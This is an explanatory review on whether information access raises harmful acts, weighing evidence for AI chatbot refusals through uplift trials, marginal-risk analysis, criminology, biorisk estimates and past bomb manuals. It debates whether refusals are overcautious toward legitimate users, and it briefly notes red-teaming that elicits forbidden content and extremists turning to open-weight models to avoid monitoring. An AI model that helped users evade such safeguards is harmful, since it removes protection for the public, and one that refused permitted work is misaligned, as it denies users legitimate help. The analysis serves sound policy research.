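# Does access to information increase harmful acts? The evidence behind AI content restrictions

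## How information could lead to harm, and how to test whether it does

AI companies train their chatbots to refuse some requests, such as requests for help making a biological weapon, breaking into a computer system or ending one's life. An output restriction is a rule or filter that stops a model from giving certain content to a user. The measures that enforce it, called safeguards, are refusals the model learned in training, filters on what users type and what the model produces, and account suspensions. These restrictions rest on the theory that certain information helps people do harm. If the theory is right, a well-placed refusal makes somebody safer, but otherwise refusals mostly inconvenience students, nurses and security engineers with honest reasons to ask.

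The theory long predates chatbots, as disputes over printed bomb manuals show. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2019) argued in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* that biological information, more than biological materials, was becoming the main security concern, and that existing security arrangements handled it badly.

A refusal can fail to protect anyone if the user can get the same content from a search engine, a library or another model, or would be unable to do anything with it. Other models are a growing part of the problem because some are open-weight, meaning anyone can download their parameters and run or alter them, and the developer cannot enforce restrictions on those copies. Marginal risk, the harm a source of information adds beyond what other available sources already make possible, is therefore what matters for policy. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) applies this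 idea in its proposed limits for AI companies, estimating the harm that would occur without AI separately from the harm AI adds.

Experimenters measure something narrower called uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with the resources they would otherwise have, usually the internet. Companies have written commitments in roughly these terms. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that OpenAI committed to tracking whether its models give "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices. In laboratory trials, novices are people with little or no laboratory experience.

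### The chain from information to harm

To use information to cause harm, a person has to intend the harm, know a method, have the skill to carry it out, obtain the materials, find an opportunity and avoid detection long enough to finish. The bottleneck is the missing requirement that stops the attempt, and supplying anything else does not help. For example, better instructions do not bring someone closer to an attack if they already have complete instructions but no materials. According to *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026), computer security analysts also use this idea. They look for the stages of an attack that demand significant cost, expertise or effort, then consider how much AI reduces those demands.

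Information can affect more than one step in the chain. It can create intent, as when propaganda persuades a reader who had no plan. It can supply a method to someone who already wanted one. It can save time, which matters because the longer a project takes, the more likely it is that the police will notice or the planner will give up. It can also prevent errors. A chatbot differs from a book here because a user can describe a failed attempt to it and get advice.

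Skill is harder to pass on. Much of it is tacit knowledge, which people gain by practice or from a teacher and which is hard to put into written instructions. In *The Procedural Analysis of Offending and Its Relevance for Situational Prevention*, the criminologist Derek Cornish drew on cognitive science to explain how a learner starts with "knowing that", a set of facts from various sources, and turns it into "knowing how" through practice. Written instructions supply the facts, but the reader still needs practice. Only experiments can settle whether a chatbot that corrects mistakes can shorten that practice.

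### Opportunity, motive and crime scripts

Criminology offers the most developed account of why a modest obstacle might prevent a serious act. Clarke (1997), in *Situational Crime Prevention*, complained that criminologists had confused explaining crime with explaining criminals. A crime requires a suitable target and the absence of anyone able to protect it, as well as a motivated offender. Situational crime prevention therefore changes the setting rather than the offender's character, so that a specific kind of crime becomes harder, riskier, less rewarding or harder to excuse.

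The approach rests on rational choice theory, which holds that offenders weigh effort, risk and reward, however roughly. Clarke applied this even to enraged or determined people. If he is right, a refusal can prevent some harm when users could get round it, because some won't make the effort.

The standard objection is that a blocked person switches to another source, method or target, so the total amount of harm stays the same. Clarke (2012), in *Opportunity makes the thief. Really?*, answered this objection, known as displacement, with a review of 102 studies of situational measures. The reviewers found no displacement in 68 of the studies, and where they did find it, it was never complete. In 39 studies, crime also fell beyond the area or target that the measure covered. This is good evidence about locks and alley gates, but it applies less well to text because a blocked chatbot user can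 open another tab more easily than a burglar can find another street.

Criminologists include restricting information among the ways to prevent crime. *Twenty five techniques of situational prevention*, a checklist for practitioners, advises censoring details of modus operandi, meaning how an offender carried out a crime. It lists this under discouraging imitation, along with the rapid repair of vandalism. Controls on tools and weapons appear under a separate heading. They are a form of means restriction, which makes the physical means of a harmful act harder to get. Most of the reported successes in situational prevention involve physical changes of some kind.

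The placement of that entry relates to a dispute about motive. The psychologist Richard Wortley argued that situations can create the wish to offend as well as the chance, through prompts, social pressure, excuses and provocation. In *Opportunities, Precipitators and Criminal Decisions*, Cornish and Clarke (2003) accepted that such situations exist but doubted that they explain most crime. The distinction matters for chatbots because a rule against explaining methods addresses opportunity but does not stop a model from affecting motive by flattering a user's grievance.

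Cornish also developed the idea of the crime script, which sets out the steps of a crime in order. Most people know a similar script for eating in a restaurant: enter, wait for a table, order, eat, pay, leave. The steps in a professional car theft are theft, concealment, disguise, marketing and disposal. Writing out the whole sequence helps prevention officers see where they could intervene, and anyone who blames a piece of information for a crime then has to identify the step at which the offender needed it. Ekblom and Gill (2015), in *Rewriting the Script*, considered the underlying concept unclear and too narrow for the ways researchers were using it. Scripts are also of limited use for testing whether information leads to harm, because they describe how a crime unfolds without counting the people who give up at each step.

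### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented to illustrate the logic. Of 1,000 people who intend an attack, 200 know how to carry it out, and 20 of those also have the skill. Two of the 20 get the materials, and one of those two escapes detection, so one attack follows. A new source of information then raises the number who know how from 200 to 600.

| | Before | After, if skill is independent of knowledge | After, if only the original 20 have the skill |
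|---|---|---|---|
| Intend an attack | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Know how | 200 | 600 | 600 |
| Also have the skill | 20 | 60 | 20 |
| Also get the materials | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Also escape detection and attack | 1 | 3 | 1 |

If skill is independent of knowledge, 100 people in the population are skilled, and 80 of them did not already know how to carry out an attack. Eight of those 80 could get the materials, and four of the eight would also escape detection, so four people lacked only the information. The new source reaches half of everyone who did not know, so two of these four now attack, and the total rises from one to three. If the only skilled people are the 20 who already knew, nobody lacked only the information, and teaching 400 more people does not add any attacks.

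Most of the dispute over output restrictions is about the size of that group of four. A restriction prevents less harm when people can get the same information elsewhere. If skill is independent of knowledge, and 300 of the 400 newly informed people would have found the method online anyway, a chatbot's refusal withholds it from only 100 people. The refusal then prevents half an attack on average, instead of two.

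Coaching can increase attacks even when skill is the bottleneck. If only the original 20 people have the skill, but the chatbot also teaches it to one in ten of the 400 newcomers, the number of skilled people rises from 20 to 60 and attacks triple. Anyone who argues that attacks won't rise because skill is the bottleneck therefore still has to show that AI cannot teach it.

### How many steps, and how hard is the hardest?

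The philosopher Anders Sandberg and the biosecurity researcher Cassidy Nelson turned this kind of reasoning into a mathematical model in *Who Should We Fear More* (2020). In the model, an actor must pass N steps to get from intent to a biological event. Each actor has a certain power, meaning resources and ability. The chance of passing a step rises with power along an S-shaped curve, from very unlikely to very likely. Power is distributed across actors according to a power law, so weak actors are very common and strong ones very rare.

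An actor's chance of completing every step is the product of the chances at each step, so each added step reduces a weak actor's chance by a larger proportion than a strong actor's. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a weak actor passes each step one time in ten and a strong actor nine times in ten, and that there are 10,000 weak actors for every strong one. With five steps, the weak actors produce 0.1 expected successes and the strong actor produces 0.59. With two steps, the weak actors produce 100 and the strong actor 0.81. Sandberg and Nelson found the same pattern. The most likely perpetrator is a powerful actor, even though weaker actors are more numerous, but weaker actors quickly become the more likely perpetrators as the number of steps falls.

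They also found that when steps differ in difficulty, the hardest step limits what actors achieve the most. Information could therefore matter a great deal if it removes a hard step, but would have little effect if it only eases a simple one. The same power helps an actor at every step, so people who can find a method also tend to be able to carry it out. That puts the model closer to the column of the table in which nothing changes.

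Specialists disagree about whether one step is much harder than the others. Montague (2023), in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, argued that one is, and that only well-resourced actors who set out to cause harm could produce a novel agent with very large consequences. He concluded that governments should put less effort into controlling access for large numbers of people and more into intelligence gathering. Many of the experts Righetti (2025) interviewed for *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* said that no single technical step would block every attempt, and that removing several barriers at once could multiply the risk. The two accounts differ partly because Montague's argument concerns novel agents, while Righetti also considered known ones. Neither had data that could settle the question, and Montague said he offered his model because such data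 are missing.

Chains of probabilities are also less reliable when an opponent can adapt. The National Academies' *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* warned that such chains, which it called event trees, are insufficient on their own to model terrorism. Unlike a flood, an attacker who meets an obstacle may well choose a different agent, target or weapon, and then the numbers in the original chain no longer apply.

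### Kinds of evidence and how each misleads

One of the 17 experts interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) said that "the studies we need for AI policy are non-existent yet". That is a little harsh, since some controlled trials exist and neighbouring fields have decades of relevant work. But each kind of available evidence can mislead in its own characteristic way.

Case files (court records, police reports, histories of past plots) are the only source of evidence about people who really intended harm. They show what an attacker read, bought and tried, but they leave out the readers who did nothing. Finding the same manual in the homes of 40 out of 50 attackers would be much weaker evidence that the manual contributed to the attacks if 100,000 other people owned a copy, and the files don't record how many did. Failed plots are often more informative than successful ones, because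 when a plotter had sound instructions and still could not make the weapon, something other than knowledge of the method was the obstacle.

Before-and-after studies compare the rate of harm before and after a change. Their results can depend on easily overlooked details, such as which cars a steering-lock law covers. England required the locks only on new cars, and thieves moved to older ones. Germany required them on all cars, and thefts fell at once and stayed down. Clarke recalls that critics took the two results as support for both sides. A researcher with only the English figures would have concluded that locks just move crime around. Restricting one chatbot while others still answer the same question resembles the English policy. If harm fell less than hoped, researchers would learn little about how a restriction on every model would work.

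Something else may have changed at the same time, so these studies need a comparison. German motorcycle thefts fell from 153,153 in 1980 to 54,208 in 1986 as the authorities progressively enforced a helmet law, apparently because a thief without a helmet was easy to spot. Car thefts rose from 64,131 to 70,245 over the same years, so a general decline in vehicle theft is an unlikely explanation. Such a clean comparison is seldom possible with information, because it spreads gradually, often without a clear starting date, and reaches almost everyone.

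Cross-country correlations are hard to interpret because countries differ in many ways. In the mid-1980s the homicide rate in the United States was eight times that of England and Wales, although rates for most other crimes were similar, and Clarke and his colleague Pat Mayhew attributed the gap to gun ownership. The similarity in other crimes supports their explanation, but a comparison of only two countries cannot rule out every other explanation. The method is even weaker for online information, because people in most rich countries can read the same web pages, which leaves little variation to compare.

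Randomised trials deal with both problems. Researchers randomly assign people to work with or without an AI model, and the difference between the groups' results is the effect of access. Researchers cannot ethically set participants a dangerous task, so they use a harmless stand-in. Vaccaro and colleagues caution that performance on a stand-in does not always predict performance on the real task, and suggest first checking that it predicts results on other, similar tasks. An easy stand-in can also hide an effect altogether. In a laboratory pilot, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), volunteers without AI mostly completed the protocol, which left little room for AI to help. Participants also are not trying to hurt anyone or avoid the police, so a trial can provide evidence about the knowledge and skill links of the chain but very little about the other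 links.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists further problems with such trials. People in the control group may secretly use AI, which shrinks the measured difference between groups. Models also change quickly, and a result describes only the model, task and users tested.

Researchers disagree even about the statistical standards. The same guidelines require a significance level of 0.005 for a new causal claim, at which chance alone would produce a false positive once in 200 trials. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend 0.05, or once in 20, because they consider it worse to miss a dangerous model than to raise a false alarm. A trial with a p-value of 0.02 would count as showing uplift under their standard but not under the stricter one.

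Researchers can express uplift as a ratio or as a difference, and estimating harm requires the difference. Vaccaro and colleagues favour the ratio, performance with AI divided by performance without it, and give five as an example of the smallest effect worth worrying about. But a rise in success from 0.1% to 0.5% is a ratio of five and adds only four successful people per thousand, while a rise from 30% to 60% is a ratio of two and adds 300.

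Safeguard tests are the most common evidence, but they are the least direct test of whether information leads to harm. In red-teaming, testers try to make a model produce forbidden content. Vaccaro and colleagues observe that these exercises end when the content appears and rarely include a baseline, such as what the same testers could have done with a web search. The result shows that a safeguard can fail, but not that the failure helped anyone. Similarly, a company that finds its filter stops 99% of dangerous requests still does not know whether it has prevented an attack.

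### Why catastrophes leave almost no data

AI companies worry most about the harms with the least data on past cases. The Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, advised that assessments of deliberate misuse would have low certainty because data is limited, and that they would have to model intent as well as consequences.

Righetti estimated a 0.15% annual chance that a lone attacker or very small group would start an epidemic. His calculation started with the number of people with relevant training and multiplied through to the number of deaths. If AI gave a further tenth of science graduates the necessary laboratory ability, and helped with planning too, he expected the chance to rise to 1.0%, adding about 12,000 expected deaths a year, before any further precautions. His 90% ranges were 0.02% to 1.4% without that help and 0.15% to 13% with it, so they overlap. One input is the share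 of trained people who would try in a given year, which he set at well under one in a million. No register records that share, so he inferred it from case studies, comparisons with other rare events and expert judgement. Six specialists and five experienced forecasters who reviewed the work gave somewhat lower central estimates, from 0.1% rising to 0.6%.

It would take a very long time to tell from actual attacks which of these figures is right. If the annual risk is 0.15%, the chance of ten years without an attack is 98.5%. If it is 1.0%, the chance is still about 90%. A decade without an attack would therefore barely help researchers tell whether AI had made no difference or had raised the risk nearly sevenfold. More common harms give researchers enough cases to count, but the findings apply to rarer harms only where the bottleneck is the same, and a crime that one person can commit with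 household tools shares few steps with a weapons programme.

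## Three views on restricting information

Almost everyone in this debate accepts some version of the chain from intent to attack. They disagree about which link is the main obstacle for attackers, and about who should get the benefit of the doubt until that is known. Some hold that a lack of information still stops a few dangerous people, and that a possible catastrophe justifies withholding it on incomplete evidence. Others think that skill, materials and attackers' preferences matter far more than information. A third camp counts only the harm beyond what existing sources allow, and expects anyone who proposes a restriction to demonstrate it. The camps overlap. Sayash Kapoor and Rishi Bommasani, who led an influential paper on marginal risk, also co-wrote a sceptical review of AI and biological weapons.

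### Information as a barrier worth defending

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. Company policy requires them once a model can significantly help people with "basic STEM backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had not established that Opus 4 had this capability, but could no longer rule it out because the model did clearly better than its predecessor on the relevant tests. Anthropic's shorter statement, *Activating ASL-3 Protections*, adds that the company may relax the protections if further testing shows that the model does not need them.

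OpenAI reasoned in much the same way. In June 2025, it said in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) that it expected its next models to reach "High" capability, meaning that they could give meaningful help to novices with basic relevant training who wanted to create a biological or chemical threat. It thought it unacceptable to wait for an attack before deciding how much protection was enough. A month later it applied the label to ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that carries out tasks on a computer, although it admitted in the *ChatGPT agent System Card* that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model met the definition. Fortune (2025) reported that the OpenAI researcher Boaz Barak had publicly said that releasing the model without strong safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible". OpenAI then applied the same label to one of its GPT-5 models for the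 same reason. In *Risky Business*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit security organisation, lists the classification of ChatGPT agent among the practices that other developers should copy.

Neither company claimed to have shown that its model could help a novice build a weapon. The case for restrictions rests on how bad the outcome could be and on reasons for thinking it plausible. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) explains those reasons. (LLMs are large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots.) People who wanted weapon instructions once needed a printed manual and later searched the web, so Anthropic expects them to ask chatbots next. It thinks chatbots could help them more than earlier sources did, because a chatbot can troubleshoot and because much of what is online is misleading or contradictory.

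Biology gets priority for two reasons. An infection can spread far beyond the place where somebody releases it, unlike the effects of most weapons. Biotechnology has also become cheaper and more standardised, so difficulty getting materials stops fewer people than it used to. If that is right, know-how matters more than it did, and a chatbot might supply it.

The specialists Anthropic consulted described weapons work as difficult, prone to failure and often dependent on one or more bottleneck steps. Anthropic concluded that most of the danger lies in repeated help over a long project, so it does not aim its protections at single facts that anyone can look up, such as the formula of a well-known nerve agent. It keeps its detailed attack scenarios secret to avoid encouraging attempts. This is a sensible precaution, but it means outsiders can't check whether a chatbot could remove the bottlenecks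 the company has in mind.

Anthropic also cites its own trials, in which people using Claude 4 models wrote much better attack plans than people using only the internet. However, a laboratory pilot with an earlier model found no uplift. Everyone in the pilot did surprisingly well, which the company took as a hint that tacit knowledge may be a smaller obstacle than many believe. The pilot is weak evidence either way, because it had only eight participants and they followed basic protocols. If beginners can manage without AI, the skill barrier is lower than sceptics think, but AI also has less to add.

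To put numbers on the argument from severity, Williams, Righetti and colleagues' *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025) is useful. They surveyed 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters. The median specialist gave a 0.3% annual chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people, rising to 1.5% if language models gained several abilities, including solving virology problems as well as a top team of virologists. That increase of 1.2 percentage points amounts to 1,200 expected deaths a year, counting only 100,000 deaths per epidemic. If a restriction prevented a tenth of those deaths, a share chosen only for illustration, it would save 120 lives a year on average. That would justify considerable inconvenience to biologists, though perhaps not if the restriction also slowed the search for treatments. But the 1,200 comes from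 expert guesses, and nobody has measured what share of the added risk a refusal would remove.

### Esvelt and the growing pool of capable people

Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued for withholding information before chatbots were part of the debate. In *Delay, Detect, Defend* (Esvelt, 2022), he first estimated how many people could follow the simplest published protocols for assembling a virus. The United States had awarded about 2,500 doctorates in virology over 20 years. He estimated that at least three times as many scientists in related fields had the same ability, and that the country trains about a third of such people worldwide. This gives a total of about 10,000 Americans and 30,000 people worldwide.

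Esvelt expected the pool to grow because techniques spread. By his account, other laboratories can typically reproduce a leading laboratory's advance within a year, undergraduates within five years, and high school students after 12 or 13. Scientists increasingly write protocols so that readers won't need tacit knowledge, and he thought they had broadly succeeded.

Most of these people are harmless, and most governments don't want a weapon that would also infect their own citizens. Esvelt worried about a small group he called zealots, who want mass death rather than bargaining power and can't be deterred by threats of retaliation. He argued that in 2022 they lacked only the knowledge of which virus to make, since nobody had publicly identified one likely to start a new pandemic. Once scientists published such a finding, he thought, thousands of people would have everything they needed to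 cause one.

Esvelt's calculation depends heavily on his estimate of a 1% chance each year that somebody would deliberately release any given identified virus. He considered this conservative because educated people with murderous aims have existed before, including a trained virologist in the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. At that rate, he calculated, identifying such viruses would kill a hundred people for every person it might save. At 0.01%, the deaths and the lives saved would balance. A few historical cases can show that the rate is above zero, but not whether it is nearer 1% or 0.01%.

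Esvelt saw secrecy as a temporary measure that would give countries time to build systems that detect new outbreaks and equipment that protects essential workers. A few years' delay is worth having if people use the time, which is a strong point against the common complaint that information always gets out eventually.

His proposals concerned scientists, funders and journals. The argument extends to AI only if a model could work out something unpublished or bring published methods within reach of people outside the 30,000, because a chatbot that repeats a textbook does not give a zealot the missing piece. The Frontier Model Forum, which AI companies set up to work on safety, sees some risk of this kind. Its *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that AI systems able to plan and run work across specialised biological software could make misuse easier, faster and more sophisticated,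 in ways that testing each technology separately might miss. It describes these concerns as preliminary.

Esvelt's ideas have reached company policy quite directly through SecureBio, a non-profit he co-founded, which describes *Delay, Detect, Defend* as its founding framework. Anthropic consulted SecureBio's staff about weapons scenarios. SecureBio also designed the virology test on which Claude went from scoring below specialists to scoring well above them within a year.

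### Other barriers, and the tools attackers choose

Terrorism researchers tend to start from what attackers have done, and many of them are less worried as a result. Andrew Glazzard, David McIlhatton and Paul Martin, security scholars at Coventry University, argued in 2026 that the risk of terrorists misusing generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) is often overstated. They used the psychologist James Gibson's concept of an affordance, something that an environment lets a person or animal do. A tree can provide food, a lookout or an escape route, depending on who needs it. Attackers likewise find uses for tools that the designers never intended. In the 1970s the Provisional IRA discovered that a cheap Swiss timer, sold to remind motorists when their parking expired, worked reliably in bombs. A tool can also have a false affordance, which means that it looks useful but doesn't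 work as the user hoped.

To judge how useful generative AI would be to a terrorist, the three scholars combined two lists of features that make a technology attractive to attackers. Ronald Clarke, the criminologist who developed situational crime prevention, and Graeme Newman wrote one in 2007. Audrey Kurth Cronin, a historian of terrorism and technology, wrote the other.

| | Clarke and Newman | Cronin |
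|---|---|---|
| Capability: what the tool can do | Multi-purpose, removable, reliable | Multi-use, transportable, concealable, mature, customisable |
| Availability: how easily an attacker can use it | Undetectable, obtainable, uncomplicated, safe | Accessible, cheap, simple to use, commercially available |
| Effect: what using it achieves | Destructive, enjoyable | Effective |

Chatbots do well on availability because they are cheap, simple and widespread. On capability, Glazzard and his colleagues saw gains in speed and volume, mainly in producing propaganda and researching targets. But terrorists could already research targets from a laptop, and the scholars found little evidence that chatbots' answers lead to new methods of attack. When terrorists innovate, they usually use ordinary objects. Al-Qaeda put substantial resources into chemical, biological and radiological weapons in the 1990s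 and early 2000s but never demonstrated a serious operational capability. On effect, more propaganda does not mean more recruits, because people resist persuasion and everyone else is producing more material too.

The scholars acknowledge that nobody has validated either list empirically. Both lists also describe the typical attacker, who wants something cheap that works. Esvelt's argument concerns an unusual attacker, who has scientific training and no interest in an easier weapon, so the two sides could both be right about the attackers they describe. If 999 attackers in 1,000 choose a knife or a vehicle, the lists are excellent guides to terrorism but little help in judging the risk of a pandemic.

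Glazzard and his colleagues also point to earlier warnings. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, British prime minister Tony Blair told Parliament that terrorism and weapons of mass destruction together threatened the British way of life. In 2009 President Barack Obama warned that terrorists might cause mass disruption with a few keystrokes. No one has yet confidently attributed a destructive cyberattack to a terrorist organisation. Meanwhile, terrorists turned to knives and vehicles, and used new technology mostly to broadcast what they had done. The researchers who had worried about livestreamed attacks were more accurate than those who predicted digital catastrophe.

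This record is a good reason to distrust confident forecasts, but it is weaker evidence about rare catastrophes, since a decade without one does little to rule them out. Attackers using the earlier technologies also had to find their own expertise. The record is a good guide to the future unless AI can provide some of that expertise, in which case the record is a poorer guide.

The Coventry scholars argue that a mistaken alarm can do harm even if its only apparent effect is to make chatbots more cautious. Security agencies have limited money and even less attention, and the hours they spend on imagined attacks leave fewer for likelier ones. The scholars fear what the legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Timur Kuran called an availability cascade, in which a belief seems more plausible because people keep repeating it. Their example of where that can lead is the invasion of Iraq.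 A chatbot's refusal does far less harm than an invasion, so the comparison is more relevant to what governments might do in a panic than to what a chatbot should decline to answer. The point about attention does apply to AI companies, whose safety staff also have to choose what to work on.

The same emphasis on other barriers appears in biology. Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) reviewed the published evidence at the end of 2024 in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*. No study comparing a language model with the internet alone had shown a statistically significant improvement in people's ability to plan an attack. They also argued that even a real improvement would affect only an early stage, because an attacker would still need training, equipment and materials to make and release the agent. No study had connected better access to information with success at those later stages. They concluded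 that AI's biological harms "remain a future risk rather than an immediate threat", but warned readers against taking this as a dismissal.

Half of that argument quickly became outdated. Anthropic's 2025 planning trials, which used newer models, found an advantage over the internet that the earlier studies had not found. The older results never ruled out an effect anyway, because small trials can miss a real one. The point about later stages has held up better, because writing a plan does not show that someone can carry it out. Peppin and colleagues wanted researchers to study the whole chain, and to pay more attention to AI models built for biology than to general chatbots. Studying the whole chain is hard to object to, whatever one thinks about refusals.

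*The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, by the terrorism analysts Broekaert and Colin Clarke (not the criminologist Clarke), takes a middle position. They studied how supporters of the Islamic State adopt new technology. They criticise the assumption that terrorists always master new tools first, and judge that AI makes the worst scenarios more severe but the likely ones only moderately so. Yet they think that small gains in efficiency can add up to large effects. In their account, violent groups adopting a technology start with clumsy experiments, then go through repeated refinement and a breakthrough, and finally enter a contest with the authorities. If they are right, early use would be unimpressive even for a tool that later proves dangerous. They also note that Cronin's theory favours technologies that reinforce one another, which makes AI combined with drones or biological software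 more worrying than a chatbot alone.

### Only marginal risk counts

A policymaker could accept everything Anthropic says about severity and still ask what a particular restriction would change. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out a procedure for answering that question for open-weight models. The method comes from computer security, where analysts describe a threat in detail before deciding how to counter it.

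The procedure has six steps. The analyst first names the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources, then describes the risk that exists without the new model and the defences already in place. The analyst next presents evidence of marginal risk, considers how easily society could defend against any added harm, and states the assumptions and uncertainties behind the assessment. Kapoor and colleagues applied the procedure to two cases and got very different results.

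| Step | Finding software flaws automatically | Sexual images altered to show a real person without consent |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Individual hackers, small groups and states | Individuals and online groups targeting acquaintances or public figures |
| Existing risk | Attackers already had automated tools | Photo editing and face-swapping already produced such images |
| Existing defences | Layered security and rewards for reporting flaws | Platforms could remove images, but the software had spread widely |
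| Evidence of marginal risk | No known successful use of open models by attackers | Vast numbers of images and real victims |
| Ease of defence | Defenders could use the same models | Blocking the models was not feasible, though acting against distribution was |
| Main assumption | Defenders keep better tools as models improve | People will go on misusing models already released |

They judged the marginal risk low for software flaws and considerable for the images. Both judgments were about the models of early 2024. The first depends on a stated assumption about how attack and defence will develop, so anyone who relies on it today has to check that assumption again. The second shows that considering marginal risk is not just a way of opposing every restriction. Photo editing had existed for decades, but they still judged the added risk considerable because the new models let people without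 skill make convincing images of a specific person.

Kapoor and colleagues then scored seven published studies of misuse against the six steps and found six of the studies incomplete. One was a 2023 paper Esvelt co-wrote on whether open-weight models would give many people access to pandemic agents. Kapoor and colleagues agreed that models could produce accurate information on the subject, but noted that the internet could too and that information might not be the main obstacle. They stressed that an incomplete study isn't necessarily wrong, but it can't show by itself that the model adds to the risk.

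These requirements are demanding for anyone who proposes an output restriction. Supporters of a rule against explaining a certain family of laboratory techniques, for example, would have to say whom they expect to stop, what that person could learn from a library or another chatbot, and which existing controls would catch the person later. They would also need evidence that the explanation makes a difference, and a reason to restrict it rather than strengthen a defence elsewhere. Few existing restrictions have a public justification that covers all of these points.

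The framework has limits, some of which its authors list. It does not weigh the risks of a release against the benefits, and it can't assess dangers that nobody has thought of. The choice of baseline is another difficulty. If each of 20 successive models raises a risk by 5% over the one before, each looks almost harmless compared with its predecessor, but together they multiply the risk by more than two and a half. Anthropic avoids this problem by comparing its model with what was possible without any language models. That baseline is suited to measuring how much difference AI as a whole has made. To learn what one company's refusal prevents, an analyst has to count every other model that would answer, so a restriction can look vital by the first measure and pointless by the second.

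The deeper disagreement with the AI companies is about the burden of proof. Anthropic added protections because it could not rule a danger out, while Kapoor and colleagues want evidence that the danger exists. An inconclusive test would therefore lead them to opposite decisions. How easily one can undo a mistake should matter. A company can lift a refusal within days if the fear proves groundless, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have copied it. That favours caution while testing is under way, but not keeping a restriction for years without looking for evidence.

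### The facts that would settle it

The oldest dispute is over whether people who read instructions act on them. If nearly all readers are merely curious, each refusal prevents very little harm, and the case for withholding common information about common crimes is weak. Esvelt's argument about pandemics requires only one reader in a great many to act, but it fails if nobody with the necessary skill would do so. Supporters of restriction have so far inferred how often skilled people would act from a few notorious individuals.

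Both sides of the debate over whether written help can replace skill cite Esvelt's figure of 30,000 people who could make use of biological information. Esvelt offered it as a sign of how many people already could, while Peppin and colleagues cite it to show how few can. The group will become much larger if good instructions and patient advice can replace years of laboratory experience; otherwise, it will grow only as fast as universities train people.

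People also disagree about whether AI adds anything to a search engine. *GPT Agent Is Standing By* quotes Barak acknowledging, when OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, that some people think models only provide what a search would find. Nearly everyone who tests models now uses internet access as the baseline, so the disagreement is mostly about which results matter. A better score on a written plan matters much more to someone who thinks planning is the main obstacle than to someone who thinks laboratory work is.

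Finally, determined people may look for ways around restrictions. Broekaert and Clarke found Islamic State supporters discussing open-weight models because no company could see their questions. Esvelt would reply that delay is enough, and Clarke the criminologist that many people give up at modest obstacles. Both could be right about some users. A refusal has most of its effect on people who need only good advice to cause harm and would not find it elsewhere, and no one has yet reliably counted them.

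## Attack manuals and extremist propaganda before chatbots

People could get bomb-making instructions long before chatbots existed. Police files, court records and prison assessments now cover several decades of cases in which people had such instructions and wanted to hurt somebody. These records show what some of these people read and how much it helped them.

### What US investigators found in 1997

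After the Oklahoma City bombing of April 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein proposed a ban on distributing bomb-making information if the distributor intended it to be used for a crime or knew that it probably would be. House and Senate negotiators took the ban out of an anti-terrorism bill and instead told the attorney general to study how easily people could get the information and whether attackers had used it.

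Bomb-making instructions were easy to find before chatbots. Staff at the US Department of Justice (1997) found at least 50 publications in the Library of Congress largely about making explosives and other weapons, and more than 110 bomb-making texts on a single website. Manuals written for soldiers, farmers and road builders contained equally useful information. A rule aimed at bomb manuals would not have covered every source. A bombing suspect in Kansas told investigators that he had worked from a Reader's Digest article about the hunt for a murderer.

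Evidence that people used attack manuals came mostly from searches of suspects' homes. Investigators found manuals among the belongings of people connected with the 1993 World Trade Center bombing, and in the home of Walter Leroy Moody, who had murdered a federal judge and a lawyer with bombs. Officials treated possession as strong circumstantial evidence of use, but conceded that they sometimes had no hard evidence. Sometimes the link was closer. Three people in Oklahoma followed a manual while preparing to bomb a civil rights organisation, and members of a Minnesota tax protest group learned to make a poison from a mail-order pamphlet. The FBI arrested both groups before they attacked anyone, so neither case shows how well the instructions would have worked.

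The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms counted at least 30 bombings and four attempted bombings between 1985 and June 1996, about three a year, in which investigators recovered bomb-making literature that suspects had taken from the internet. The department did not say how many bombers had no such literature, or how many people downloaded it without building a bomb. The FBI had found that bombings increased almost fourfold between 1984 and 1994, but the department said it had "no empirical data" on what share of the increase, if any, came from bomb-making information. The bureau and the FBI still expected manuals to keep playing a significant part in terrorism. Congress later passed a ban similar to Feinstein's. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* (2003), it covers people who distribute the information intending a violent federal crime or knowing that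 the recipient intends one.

The department's study reported that officials had recorded about 117 threats to set off a nuclear device since 1970, and that about half contained sketches or phrases from public sources, including thrillers. As far as the department knew, nobody had built a working nuclear weapon from published information. Public sources could make a threat look serious, but something other than access to them stopped people from carrying the threats out.

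Two boys in Massachusetts, aged 11 and 14, were badly burned in 1996 while following instructions from the internet. The department worried about youthful experiments like this as well as about terrorism. Teenagers are presumably more likely than terrorists to give up when a search fails, so a restriction could prevent injuries among them even if it never stops a terrorist.

### Magazines written for attackers

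In 2010 al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen launched *Inspire*, an English-language online magazine that combined propaganda with instructions. Its editors told readers they were bringing military training into the kitchen, to spare them the difficulty of travelling to a camp. If written instructions can turn sympathisers into attackers, there should be some evidence that a magazine with that purpose and a worldwide audience did so.

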